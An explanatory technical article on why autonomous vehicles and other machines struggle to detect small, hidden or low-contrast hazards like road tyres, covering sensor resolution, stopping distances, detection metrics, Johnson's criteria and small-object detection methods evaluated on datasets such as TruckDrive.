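# Detection of small, hidden and poorly resolved hazards by safety-critical machines

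## What makes a hazard hard for a machine to see?

Autonomous cars, trucks, trains, drones, farm machines and factory vehicles use sensors and software, together called a perception system, to detect things they must not hit. Low-visibility hazards are much harder to detect than, for example, a bus 30 metres ahead in daylight. These hazards are objects that are dangerous to hit but are small, partly or wholly hidden, or poorly resolved in the sensor data, such as a shed tyre on a road or a child behind a parked van.

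At 2:34 one morning in May 2026, a Waymo car driving itself through Mesa, Arizona, at 45 mph hit debris with its front left tyre and had to be towed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo reported the collision under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to notify the US road safety regulator of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page reproduces the account. Waymo did not identify the debris or explain why the car hit it. An imagined but ordinary case makes the detection process easier to follow. A car is doing 110 km/h on an unlit motorway, and a black tyre lies flat on the road 100 metres ahead, 3.3 seconds away.

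### From sensor to brake

The first step is sensing, in which cameras, lasers and radars sample the scene many times a second. Some of those samples may fall on the tyre. Detection software then searches the data for patterns that suggest an object and draws a box around each candidate. Classification labels the box (tyre, car, pedestrian, unknown). Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, which gives a steadier position and a speed, and helps filter out detections that appear only once. The machine then decides whether to brake, steer around the object, pass over it or carry on, and a control program turns a decision to brake into brake pressure.

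*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical arrangement in slightly coarser blocks: perception, prediction of how other road users will move, planning and control. Separate blocks are easier to debug and replace, but each works only with what the previous one passes on, often little more than a position, a speed and a few similar descriptors. If detection misses the tyre, the planner treats the lane as empty. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and laser data, notes that nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors accumulating along such a chain in real time.

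Many newer systems train the whole chain together, "end to end", so that the quality of the final driving shapes every stage. They still have internal structure, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines them by how tightly their learned parts are coupled around the driving task. With either design, the tyre still has to leave a usable trace in the sensor data.

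How much classification matters is debatable. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), a study of automated trains, argues that machine-learned classification of obstacles is not ready for licensing, and that a simple, fast driving decision should depend on whether an object is present, regardless of what it is. It therefore uses plain cubes with edges of 50 cm to 3 m as test obstacles. This approach works for a train, which cannot steer. A car has more options, and an object's height helps it choose among them, because a flattened cardboard box and a tyre call for different responses. A tyre lying flat is about 20 cm high, which is lower than the smallest test cube.

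### What the sensors measure

The table shows how many samples would land on a tyre 65 cm across and 20 cm high at 100 metres, calculated from geometry alone. The camera and lidar are models that researchers have used in recent recordings of road hazards; the other rows give typical values.

| Sensor | What it measures | Example of resolution | On the tyre at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour of light | 3848 × 2168 pixels over 53° × 29° | About 25 × 8 pixels |
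| Lidar | Distance, by timing laser light | 2000 × 128 points over 360° × 40° | About 2 points |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | About 1° of angle | Less than one resolution cell |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | 640 × 512 pixels | About 8 × 2 pixels with a 30° lens |
| Low-resolution depth sensor | Distance, by timing infrared light | As few as 8 × 8 zones | Out of range |

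A camera has by far the finest grid, and the number of its pixels that an object covers, the pixels on target, is the usual measure of how much detail it has captured. But a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Two cameras side by side (a stereo pair) can supply one, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The shift in pixels, called disparity, is

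$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing of the cameras and *Z* the distance.

The formula also shows why stereo struggles with low objects. Suppose two cameras are 1.5 m above the road and 23 cm apart, with a focal length of about 2,670 pixels. The line of sight that touches the top of the tyre at 100 m would meet the road at 115 m if the tyre weren't there. The disparity is 6.1 pixels for the top of the tyre and 5.3 for the road behind it. This difference of 0.8 pixels is the only evidence that something sticks up from the road, so software that smooths its depth estimates even slightly will make the tyre indistinguishable from the road.

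Lidar measures distance by timing the round trip of infrared laser light, usually at a wavelength of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Each reflection from a surface, called a return, adds a point to a three-dimensional cloud. The distances are accurate, but the points are sparse, and lidar detects a surface only if enough light comes back. According to *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, dark car paint can absorb as much as 95% of the laser light that reaches it. Black rubber poses the same kind of problem.

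Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo. One degree of angle spans about 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m, so a radar with one-degree resolution measures the tyre together with much of the road around it. Thermal cameras need no headlights, because they record the heat that objects give off. A tyre that has just come off a truck is warm and stands out, but after lying on the road for hours it may be close to the road's temperature. The low-resolution depth sensors in small drones, household robots and some factory equipment reach only a few metres. If a sensor has 8 zones across a 45° view, each zone covers about 20 cm at a distance of 2 m, and a thin cable or a table leg fills only part of one.

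For *Too Tiny to See*, Miekkala, Brucker and colleagues (2026) laid tyres, pallets, exhaust pipes and bumpers on roads in North America and northern Europe and recorded them from parked vehicles at set distances, with several camera systems and lidars. The lidars sometimes returned only one point from an object, which was not enough to separate it from the ground. The camera methods produced dense surfaces in which distant objects merged with the road, much as expected from the disparity arithmetic. In the winter recordings, made on a snow-covered highway by day and night, the objects stood at 25, 50, 75 and 100 m. Although the two main lidars exceed 200 m on reflective targets, some of the lidars could not reach the objects at 100 m in those conditions, so they left the 100 m recordings out of the evaluation. The two points in the table are therefore a best case.

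Their overall ranking put cameras ahead of lidar at preserving an object's shape. The top-ranked system combines ordinary high-resolution cameras with gated ones, which fire a laser flash and open the shutter only for light returning from a chosen distance. This result deserves some caution because several members of the team had developed the winning method. It also processed images of 3072 × 1536 pixels, while limited computing power meant the plain stereo methods received images shrunk to about 1000 × 512. The higher resolution may explain part of its lead. The score also measures how faithfully a shape is preserved, not whether a car would have detected the object and braked.

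### Too few samples, blocked samples, faint samples

A hazard can be hard to detect because too few samples fall on it. Doubling the distance to an object halves the width and height of its image, leaving a quarter of the pixels. Software can reduce the samples further. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), which presents highway recordings from a truck fitted with many sensors, reports that the camera-based networks tested had to shrink the 8-megapixel images threefold in each direction to fit the available computing power. The tyre at 100 m would go from 25 × 8 pixels to roughly 8 × 3.

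Occlusion, where another object blocks some or all of the sensor's view, is a separate difficulty. The tyre may lie hidden behind the car in front until that car swerves. A driver or machine following two seconds behind then has about two seconds before reaching it, however good the sensors are. Ghilotti and colleagues put the stopping distance of a loaded truck at 120 km/h at 150 to 200 m, which takes 4.5 to 6 seconds to cover at that speed. More pixels do not help detect an object that is wholly hidden. Partial occlusion is less severe, but it reduces the number of samples on the object and can hide the part of the outline that made it recognisable.

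The third difficulty is contrast. Even if many samples land on the tyre, they may differ too little from the surrounding samples for the machine to detect it. Every sensor adds random variation, or noise, to its measurements, and a dark object on dark asphalt has to stand out from that noise. Darkness, fog and glare make this harder by weakening the light from the object or adding light from elsewhere.

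These difficulties compound one another. Suppose the road has an average brightness of 20 units and the tyre 17, while noise shifts each pixel by about 5 units at random. The noise in a single pixel is larger than the 3-unit difference, so one pixel provides almost no evidence of a tyre. Averaging over *n* pixels divides the noise by the square root of *n*. Across the tyre's 200 pixels at 100 m, the noise falls to 0.35 units, so the difference is more than eight times the noise and easy to detect. At 300 m the tyre covers about 22 pixels and the ratio drops to 2.8. If a crest in the road also hides the lower half, the ratio drops to 2.0, and noise will regularly make patches of bare road look just as dark. Detection is harder on real roads, because averaging does not remove tar seams, shadows and wet patches, which are not random noise.

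### Misses, false alarms and scores

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each box, typically a number between 0 and 1, and the system ignores boxes below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box labelled "tyre" with a confidence of 0.4 never reaches the planner. A miss is a hazard that the system fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of something absent or harmless, such as a patch of fresh tar.

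Suppose a car drives past ten tyres and its detector reports twelve, eight of them real. It has missed two tyres and raised four false alarms. Recall, the share of real objects that it detected, is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Precision, the share of its detections that are real objects, is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Raising the threshold might leave six reports, all of them correct. Precision would then rise to 1.0 and recall would fall to 0.6, even though the sensors and what the software has learned are unchanged.

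Testers decide whether a detection is correct by comparing the predicted box with the true one. The standard measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common pass mark is 0.5. The same position error lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one. If the detector places its box 2 pixels too high on a tyre that measures 25 × 8 pixels, the score is 0.6 and the detection passes. On a tyre that measures 8 × 3 pixels, the same error gives 0.2, and the test records both a miss and a false alarm, even though a driver would call the warning correct.

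Mean average precision, or mAP, summarizes precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. For each class of object, testers sweep the confidence threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, then average these areas over the classes. If cars and debris are the only classes, a detector that scores 0.9 on cars and 0.3 on debris has an mAP of 0.6, twice its score on debris. Many benchmarks also average over several overlap requirements, from lenient to strict.

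DINO, the best of four image detectors tested on the *TruckDrive* recordings, scored 0.639 on objects within 50 m, 0.546 from 50 to 150 m, 0.432 from 150 to 250 m and 0.153 beyond that. Ghilotti and colleagues had trained all four on the same highway data, so unfamiliar scenery does not explain the drop. The scores pool nine categories, from articulated trucks to lost cargo, so they show the trend with distance but not how likely a detector is to find a tyre. A high score also does not guarantee good driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that detection metrics may be only weakly related to what the planner needs.

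### How much harm road debris does

The best recent US figures come from *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) by the AAA Foundation, a research charity supported by the country's motor clubs. The study estimates that debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year (uncertainty range for deaths 55 to 89). Humans were driving in almost all of these crashes, so the figures measure how often debris is involved in crashes and the harm that results, but not how well machines cope with it.

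National databases do not specifically record debris, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, worked out what share of suspected debris crashes really involved debris, and applied those shares to the whole country. The share was 74% for crashes without injuries but only 28% for fatal and serious ones. An earlier AAA Foundation study estimated about 500 deaths from 2011 to 2014, but it had too few severe cases to treat them separately, and the Foundation advises against reading the two estimates as a trend. The earlier study also found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on Interstate highways, where speeds are high. *Lost and Found*, a 2016 paper by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues that presents an early collection of test images of lost cargo, cites an older figure of 25,000 debris crashes reported in 2004.

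Tyres were the most common object in the Michigan reports, with 68 of the 426 cases in which researchers identified or at least confirmed the debris. In most debris crashes, a vehicle hit the object or the object hit the vehicle. Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid the object made up 11% of the total, but a quarter of the injuries and 49% of the deaths. The AAA Foundation points out that hitting debris can be less dangerous than swerving suddenly. A machine that detects a tyre late, or mistakes a shadow for one, could cause a similar crash if it swerves.

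## How much must a sensor capture to detect a hazard in time?

A machine has to detect a hazard while it still has room to stop. The distance this takes has two parts. During the reaction time *t*, which runs from the moment the hazard becomes detectable to the moment the brakes bite, the vehicle keeps its full speed *v* and covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a steady deceleration *a*. Braking lasts *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the required detection distance is

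$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Doubling the speed doubles the reaction part of the stopping distance and quadruples the braking part. A machine's reaction time covers everything from sensing to braking, including a few extra frames to confirm the detection. The table uses an illustrative reaction time of one second. A deceleration of 7 m/s² represents a car braking hard on a dry road, and 4 m/s² represents a loaded truck or a car on a wet road.

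| Speed | Covered in 1 s of reaction | Total at 7 m/s² | Total at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 28 m | 38 m |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 57 m | 84 m |
| 110 km/h | 31 m | 97 m | 147 m |
| 120 km/h | 33 m | 113 m | 172 m |

A car that detects a tyre 100 m ahead at 110 km/h can stop with 3 m to spare on a dry road. On a wet road, it would still be travelling at about 70 km/h when it reached the tyre.

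The 172 m that a truck needs to stop from 120 km/h is within the 150 to 200 m that Ghilotti and colleagues give. They add that at this speed, a system that can see only 80 m ahead has 2.4 seconds before the truck reaches the object, and they argue that delays in sensing and planning would use up all of that time. That seems pessimistic, but 80 m is too short even with a one-second reaction, because the truck would brake over the last 47 m and still hit the object at 98 km/h.

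Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) ask for much more. In *AevaScenes*, a collection of lidar recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area, they say that a car at 60 mph (97 km/h) needs to detect obstacles at 400 m, about 15 seconds ahead. An emergency stop from that speed takes 117 m even if the car brakes at only 4 m/s². With 400 m, the car could brake very gently, at about 1 m/s², so 400 m is more a distance for comfortable planning than a safety minimum. Four of the five authors work for Aeva, which makes the lidar they used, and the longest-range version of that lidar reaches 400 m.

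### Pixels on target

The number of pixels an object covers follows from similar triangles. An object of size *S* at distance *Z* forms an image of

$$p = \frac{fS}{Z}$$

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. For a camera *W* pixels wide with a horizontal view of angle θ, *f* is *W* divided by 2 tan(θ/2). The *TruckDrive* camera is 3,848 pixels wide and has a view of 52.8°, which makes *f* about 3,880. An object 30 cm high at 200 m is then 5.8 pixels high. If the software shrinks the image threefold in each direction, as the networks tested on *TruckDrive* had to, 1.9 pixels remain.

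The lens matters as much as the pixel count. The cameras in *AevaScenes* are all 3,840 pixels wide, but some have a 120° view and others 60°. The same object at 200 m would be 1.7 pixels high in the wide view and 5 in the narrower one. Very long lenses put far more pixels on an object. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, a study for preventing bird strikes at wind farms, Nishikawa (2026) calculates that a 3,840-pixel-wide camera with a 2.3° view would put 287 pixels across a bird with a 1.5 m wingspan at 500 m. But such a camera sees a strip only 8 m wide at 200 m, so the system needs another way to work out where to point it.

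The number of pixels on target is also only an upper limit on detail. Blur can spread one distinguishable feature over several pixels, and enlarging an image adds pixels without adding information. Nishikawa estimates that air turbulence leaves about 62 distinguishable elements across that bird at 1 km, each 2.4 cm wide, or about 16 in strong turbulence, each 10 cm wide. A pixel of the *TruckDrive* camera covers 26 cm at the same distance, so on these assumptions the camera's pixels limit detail more than turbulence does.

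### Gaps between lidar lines

The long-range lidar on the *TruckDrive* truck scans about 100 lines over 30° of height. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 0.3° apart, or 1.05 m at a distance of 200 m. An object 30 cm high spans 29% of that gap, so about seven in ten single scans miss it.

Many lidars place their lines closer together near the horizon, where distant hazards appear. With a spacing of 0.1° there, the gap at 200 m shrinks to 35 cm and the chance of a hit rises to 86%, but the gaps elsewhere are wider. The spacing also depends on how the lidar is configured. Narasimhan and colleagues list the same model with a vertical view of only 19.4°, and 100 lines spread evenly across that view would be 68 cm apart at 200 m.

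Repeated scans give limited help because they follow almost the same lines. Suppose the evenly spaced lidar sits 2 m above a flat road, and the vehicle approaches the object without pitching. A line that meets the road 200 m ahead hits the object while it is between 200 and 170 m away. The next line down meets the road at 131 m, so no line hits the object between 170 and 131 m. At 120 km/h the vehicle takes 1.2 seconds to cross that stretch, and a lidar making ten scans a second misses the object about 12 times in a row.

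Real vehicles do pitch, and a tilt of 0.1° shifts the scan lines by 35 cm at 200 m. If bumps made each scan independent, five scans would give an 82% chance of at least one hit. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, combining five scans takes half a second, or about 13 m of travel at 60 mph, and moving objects smear in the combined point cloud. One hit may still not be enough, as the single lidar points in *Too Tiny to See* showed.

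In widely used lidar datasets, the number of points per object falls below ten beyond about 150 m. *AevaScenes* averages 13 to 15 points per object from 200 to 400 m, but that average includes cars, trucks and buses. Its detection benchmark also leaves out any object with fewer than five points, which would exclude much small debris at long range.

The lidar in *AevaScenes* measures speed directly, as radar does, which can make up for a shortage of points. Adding the speed measurements raised one detector's average precision for moving pedestrians beyond 200 m from 0 to 0.42. The measurements would not help in the same way to detect a tyre lying on the road, because both the tyre and the road are stationary.

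### Radar beams and weak echoes

A radar's angular resolution is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a resolution of one degree requires an antenna about 22 cm wide. One degree spans 3.5 m at 200 m, about the width of a motorway lane. Radar can separate two objects within that span if their distances or speeds differ, but a stationary object on the road has the same distance and speed as the road beside it. Narasimhan and colleagues note that even recent radars that also measure height produce 100 to 1,000 times fewer points per frame than lidar.

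Small objects also return weak echoes. The signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. An object that reflects a hundredth as strongly as a car has to be 3.2 times closer to return the same echo. A radar that can just detect the car at 300 m can't detect the object until it is 95 m away, which is too late for the truck in the table.

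An object's material and shape also affect how much signal returns to the radar. Metal reflects nearly all the radio power that strikes it. By the standard reflection formula, a thick block of common plastic struck head-on reflects about 7%, and much of the rest passes into the plastic. A metal plate lying flat can return just as faint a signal as the plastic, because it reflects most of the power forwards, away from the radar.

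### How far off is a stereo camera's distance?

Rearranged, the disparity formula gives the distance as *Z* = *fB*/*d*. At long range the disparity is small, so a small error in it changes the distance a lot. For a disparity error δ*d*, the depth error is approximately

$$\delta Z = \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta d$$

The cameras that Pinggera and colleagues used for *Lost and Found* have a focal length of 2,300 pixels and are 21 cm apart. A quarter-pixel error in matching their images gives a depth error of 20 cm at 20 m, 5 m at 100 m and 21 m at 200 m.

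An error of 5 m is tolerable for timing the brakes, since a car at 110 km/h travels that far in 0.17 seconds. Deciding whether there is an obstacle is harder, as the tyre example showed. For an object of height *S* and cameras at height *h*, the disparity difference between the object's top and the road behind it is *fBS*/(*hZ*). Pinggera and colleagues report detecting objects as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 m with few false alarms. Such an object is about 6 pixels high in their images, and if the cameras were 1.5 m above the road, the disparity difference was about 0.8 pixels. Under the dry-road assumptions in the table, 20 m is enough to stop from 40 km/h.

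Moving the cameras further apart should reduce depth error, and a truck has room for it, but it helps little if the matching software can't exploit the wider spacing. The *TruckDrive* pair is 1.57 m apart. Even with the 3,880-pixel focal length from the earlier example (the actual pair has long lenses), a quarter-pixel matching error would cause a depth error of only 1.6 m at 200 m. Yet the best network on this test had an average depth error of 20 m between 150 and 250 m. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking of the images. That explains part of it, because a quarter of a pixel in an image shrunk threefold corresponds to 4.9 m. To reach 20 m, the network's disparities must have been wrong by about one pixel of the shrunken image, or more with a longer lens.

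### Johnson's criteria for human observers

The number of pixels needed depends on the task. The best-known thresholds come from John Johnson, a US Army scientist who in 1958 measured how well people could make out military targets through night-vision equipment. Johnson measured sharpness by the finest pattern of dark and light bars an observer could resolve, and counted how many pairs of bars, or line pairs, would fit across the target's smaller dimension. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list the number of line pairs at which a group of observers succeeded half the time.

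A digital image needs at least two rows of pixels per line pair. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) also uses this conversion. The last two columns apply it to an object 30 cm high and the *TruckDrive* camera.

| Task | Line pairs for 50% success | Pixels | Distance, full image | Distance, image shrunk threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of interest is there | 1.0 | 2 | 582 m | 194 m |
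| Orientation: which way it lies | 1.4 | 2.8 | 416 m | 139 m |
| Recognition: its class, such as truck or car | 4.0 | 8 | 146 m | 49 m |
| Identification: which member of the class | 6.4 | 12.8 | 91 m | 30 m |

If the table is taken at face value, a truck that needs 172 m could detect the object in time but could not reliably recognise what it was, even with the full image.

Half the time is a poor standard for a safety system, though. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published a way to extend the thresholds to other probabilities. If *N* is the number of line pairs across the target and *N*₅₀ the number needed for 50% success, the probability of success given unlimited viewing time is

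$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^E}{1+(N/N_{50})^E}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

The probability of detection is about 95% at twice the threshold and 99.5% at three times. The object at 200 m spans 5.8 pixels, or 2.9 line pairs, which gives 99%. Shrinking it threefold leaves 0.97 line pairs and lowers the probability to 47%.

These results depend heavily on the background. Sjaardema and colleagues cite experiments from 1983 in which the detection threshold rose from 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. With the higher threshold, the formula gives 63% for the full image and 6% for the shrunken one. A 1998 compilation of eight visible-light tests found detection thresholds from 0.72 to 11.7 line pairs, a sixteenfold range. Noise, blur, viewing angle and the observer's training also affect the result. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that engineers remember the rule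 of "four pixels on target" but forget its conditions.

Later military models were designed to fix this. ACQUIRE, from 1990, accounts for both dimensions of the target and allows the threshold to vary with clutter. The Targeting Task Performance metric goes further by adding up, across all levels of detail, how far the target's contrast exceeds what the observer and equipment can detect. Its threshold has no standard value, so users have to measure it for each combination of system, scene and target.

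### Do the criteria hold for neural networks?

Engineers apply Johnson's numbers to machines, sometimes loosely. *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection* (2021) sorts its videos by target width, with boundaries at 5 and 15 pixels, and treats 15 pixels as the requirement for recognition. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) uses the same boundaries but calls 15 pixels the requirement for identification. Both papers cite Johnson and use the boundaries to group results by distance. Grouping results this way does not test whether a network's performance changes at those widths.

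*From Pixels to Planes* (Ciolino and Maddox, 2024) comes closer to a test. Ciolino and Maddox trained a small version of the YOLOv8 detector on satellite and aerial images of aircraft, degraded to between 0.3 and 2.4 m per pixel. The detector needed 0.86 m per pixel or finer to detect most aircraft accurately, particularly those with wingspans under 20 m. At that resolution, a 20 m wingspan is about 23 pixels wide, more than ten times Johnson's two. The comparison is rough, because accurate detection is a stricter standard than 50% success and Johnson counted across the smaller dimension. Wings and fuselages are also thin, so much of an aircraft is only a few pixels wide even at 0.86 m per pixel.

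A network's accuracy on small images can depend heavily on the size of the images it was trained on. Nishikawa trained 2,520 networks to tell six species of birds of prey apart, using images from 16 to 224 pixels wide. When ResNet50, a widely used network, was trained on 224-pixel images, its accuracy on images reduced to 16 pixels was 24%, barely better than the 17% expected from guessing. Versions trained on 16-pixel images reached 72%. Johnson's formula for identification gives a similar 69% at 16 pixels, but this may well be coincidence, because the birds do not fill the whole image and a six-way choice allows lucky guesses. Training on small images does not always help, and it reduced the accuracy of two much larger networks at most sizes above 16 pixels, by almost 11 percentage points in one case.

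The choice of training labels matters for detecting road hazards. According to *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), the labels in KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings, cover only objects more than 25 pixels high. With the *TruckDrive* camera, a 30 cm object is less than 25 pixels high beyond 47 m. A network trained only on labels with this cutoff would have no examples of such an object at the distances where a fast vehicle needs to detect it.

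Machines have some advantages over Johnson's observers. A network processes the whole image in every frame, whereas a person must search it and may look in the wrong place. Detection can also work with far fewer pixels than identification, and Nishikawa notes that subtracting the background is enough to find birds only a few pixels across. Background subtraction is easier at a wind farm, where the cameras that cover the surroundings are fixed, than on a moving car, where the background changes from frame to frame.

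Johnson's method also assumes that a bar pattern can stand in for a real object. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, compared networks with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best detection that the noise in an image allows. The networks matched the ideal observer for some faint patterns, but Reith and Wandell (2020) report in the journal version that the networks fell far below it for certain complex textures. A network could therefore resolve faint bars almost perfectly and still miss an equally faint piece of shredded tyre, so its threshold has to come from tests with the objects and road surfaces it will meet.

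## How are objects only a few pixels wide detected?

Most detection networks are based on designs for ordinary photographs, where the main objects fill much of the frame. Several parts of these designs make it harder to detect objects only a few pixels wide.

### Why standard detectors lose small objects

A detection network repeatedly halves the width and height of the image as it replaces brightness values with more abstract features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. After five halvings, one cell of the feature map covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image. The tyre at 100 m, which measures 8 × 3 pixels once the software has shrunk the image threefold, fills about 2% of such a cell, so the cell's features mostly describe asphalt.

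Small objects also provide few positive training examples. Many detectors lay template boxes, called anchors, over the image. An anchor counts as a positive example only if its overlap with a labelled object, measured as intersection over union, reaches a threshold such as 0.5. If the smallest anchor is 16 × 16 pixels, its overlap with a 6 × 6 object can't exceed about 0.14. Unless the designers add an exception, the network learns nothing from that object except that its surroundings are background.

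Small position errors also greatly reduce a tiny box's overlap score, as the tyre example showed. A box *w* pixels wide that is shifted sideways by one pixel has an overlap of (*w* − 1)/(*w* + 1) with the true box, which is 0.98 for a width of 100 pixels and 0.6 for a width of 4. People who draw labels by hand can easily be off by a pixel too.

*RoLID-11K* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on roadside litter in 11,565 dashcam images from England. More than 80% of the objects had an area below 32 × 32 pixels. The best detector, CO-DETR, had an average precision of 0.792 when the predicted and labelled boxes had to overlap by at least 0.5, but only 0.321 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It was much better at finding litter than at outlining it precisely, but a driving system mainly needs to find it.

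Five small, fast detectors from the YOLO family scored only 0.50 to 0.52 on the lenient test. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' coarse features and smaller input images. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because two other detectors, RT-DETR and DEIMv2, received the same 640 × 640 images and scored about 0.74. Network size can't be either, because a version of DEIMv2 with 3.5 million parameters scored 0.718, while the largest YOLO, with 59 million, scored 0.555. The design of the detector evidently matters a lot. But the team had removed all frames without litter, so the scores are weak evidence about false alarms on clean roads.

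### Finer maps, tiles and gentler losses

A common remedy is a feature pyramid, which looks for small objects on finer maps. The network enlarges its coarse maps, which carry the context, and combines them with maps from earlier layers, which retain position and detail. On a map whose cells stand for 4 × 4 pixels, the shrunken tyre is two cells wide. Such a map has 64 times as many cells as one with 32-pixel cells, so it takes more memory and time to process. A feature pyramid also can't restore detail lost when the software shrank the image before the first layer.

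Cutting the image into tiles avoids the shrinking. A 3848 × 2168 image needs twelve tiles of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and the network processes each one at full resolution. The tiles should overlap so that an object on a seam appears whole in at least one of them. The software then has to merge duplicate detections. The network also has to process the shrunken full image, because a nearby truck can span several tiles.

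Twelve passes take roughly twelve times the computation of one, but a vehicle on a flat road can skip most of them. With a focal length of 3,880 pixels and a camera 2 m above the road, the road surface from 100 m to the horizon fits into 78 of the image's 2,168 rows. Four tiles side by side cover that strip and leave room for hills and the vehicle's pitching.

Another remedy changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Plain overlap is zero whether a predicted box misses a small object by one pixel or by fifty, so the network gets no hint about which way to move the box. Generalized intersection over union adds a penalty for empty space:

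$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{C-U}{C}$$

Here *U* is the area that the two boxes cover together and *C* is the area of the smallest rectangle enclosing both. For two 4 × 4 boxes whose positions differ sideways by 5 pixels, the score is −0.11. At 50 pixels it is −0.85, so moving closer now improves the score. The normalized Wasserstein distance goes further and treats each box as a blurred blob:

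$$\text{NWD} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\frac{\Delta w^2+\Delta h^2}{4}}\right)$$

The differences are between the boxes' centres, widths and heights, and *K* is a constant close to the typical object size. With *K* set to 12 pixels, a one-pixel shift gives a value of 0.92 for a box of any size.

### What super-resolution can recover

Super-resolution software enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail. When it has only a single image to work from, the added detail comes from what it learned from other images. If a tyre and a patch of tar produce the same six pixels, the software must give the same output for both, so a sharp picture of a tyre would be no evidence that a tyre was there. Enlargement can still help a network trained on larger objects use the information already in the pixels. Training the network on small images can have a similar effect, as Nishikawa's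 bird experiments showed.

Several images of the same scene can contain more information than one. If the camera moves by half a pixel between frames, each frame samples slightly different points, and combining four suitably shifted frames can in principle double the resolution in each direction. The software has to align the frames to within a fraction of a pixel, which is harder on a moving vehicle because the object's size in the image changes from frame to frame. Combining frames can't recover detail that the lens blurred away.

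### TruckDrive and learned magnification

*TruckDrive*, the highway dataset cited in earlier sections, is the main public test of these methods at long range. Ghilotti and colleagues recorded 3,828 sequences, each 15 to 25 seconds long, in eight US states. The truck carried seven long-range lidars, three short-range lidars, ten radars and 11 to 15 cameras. About 165,000 of the 475,000 synchronized snapshots have labels, with boxes around objects up to 1,000 m away in the images and up to 400 m away in three dimensions. The category for road obstructions includes tyres, potholes and dead animals, but also cones, barrels and barricades. A "debris" score on this test therefore partly measures how well a method detects objects designed to be conspicuous.

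The distance bands in the image results are based on the height of each object's box in pixels, not on measured distance. According to the supplement by Ghilotti and colleagues, the band "beyond 250 m" contains every box less than 56 pixels high, which is the height of a car at 250 m through the long lens they used. An object 30 cm high falls into this band once it is more than 39 m away. DINO's score therefore drops from 0.639 to 0.153 as objects become smaller in the image, and most small debris counts as distant even when it is close.

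Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, magnify the distant part of the scene before shrinking the image. A network first looks at a 512 × 512 copy and estimates where the distant objects are. The software then warps the full-resolution image around that point, shrinks the result to 1024 × 1024 pixels and runs the detector on it. For a point *x* at distance *r* from the centre *o* of the magnified area, the new position is

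$$\Phi(x) = (1-w)\,x + w\left[o + \frac{\tanh(\alpha r)}{r}(x-o)\right], \qquad w = \left(1-\min\left(\frac{r}{R},1\right)\right)^p$$

Coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, *R* is the radius of the affected area, and the team set both α and *p* to 2. Close to the centre, tanh(α*r*) is almost equal to α*r* and *w* is almost 1, so the formula doubles distances from the centre. Beyond *R*, *w* is 0 and nothing moves. The ring in between is compressed to make room for the magnified centre. If *R* is 1, the stretch from *r* = 0.25 to *r* = 0.75 becomes about 22% narrower.

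Without magnification, shrinking the image to 1024 × 1024 would reduce the 25 × 8 pixel tyre to about 7 × 4 pixels. At the centre of the magnified area, the tyre would keep about 13 × 8 pixels. The extra pixels hold real detail because the software magnifies the image before it reduces the resolution.

Telescope scored an mAP of 0.326 beyond 250 m, against 0.185 for the best of nine earlier methods. That method, RFLA, was designed for small objects but barely beat the general-purpose detector DINO, which scored 0.179. The table shows the results as Ewen and colleagues added Telescope's parts one by one. The debris column covers all distances.

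| Version | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained image model with a standard detector | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.244 | 0.171 | 0.245 |
| With denoising training | 0.692 | 0.483 | 0.321 | 0.292 | 0.451 |
| With magnification as well | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.397 |

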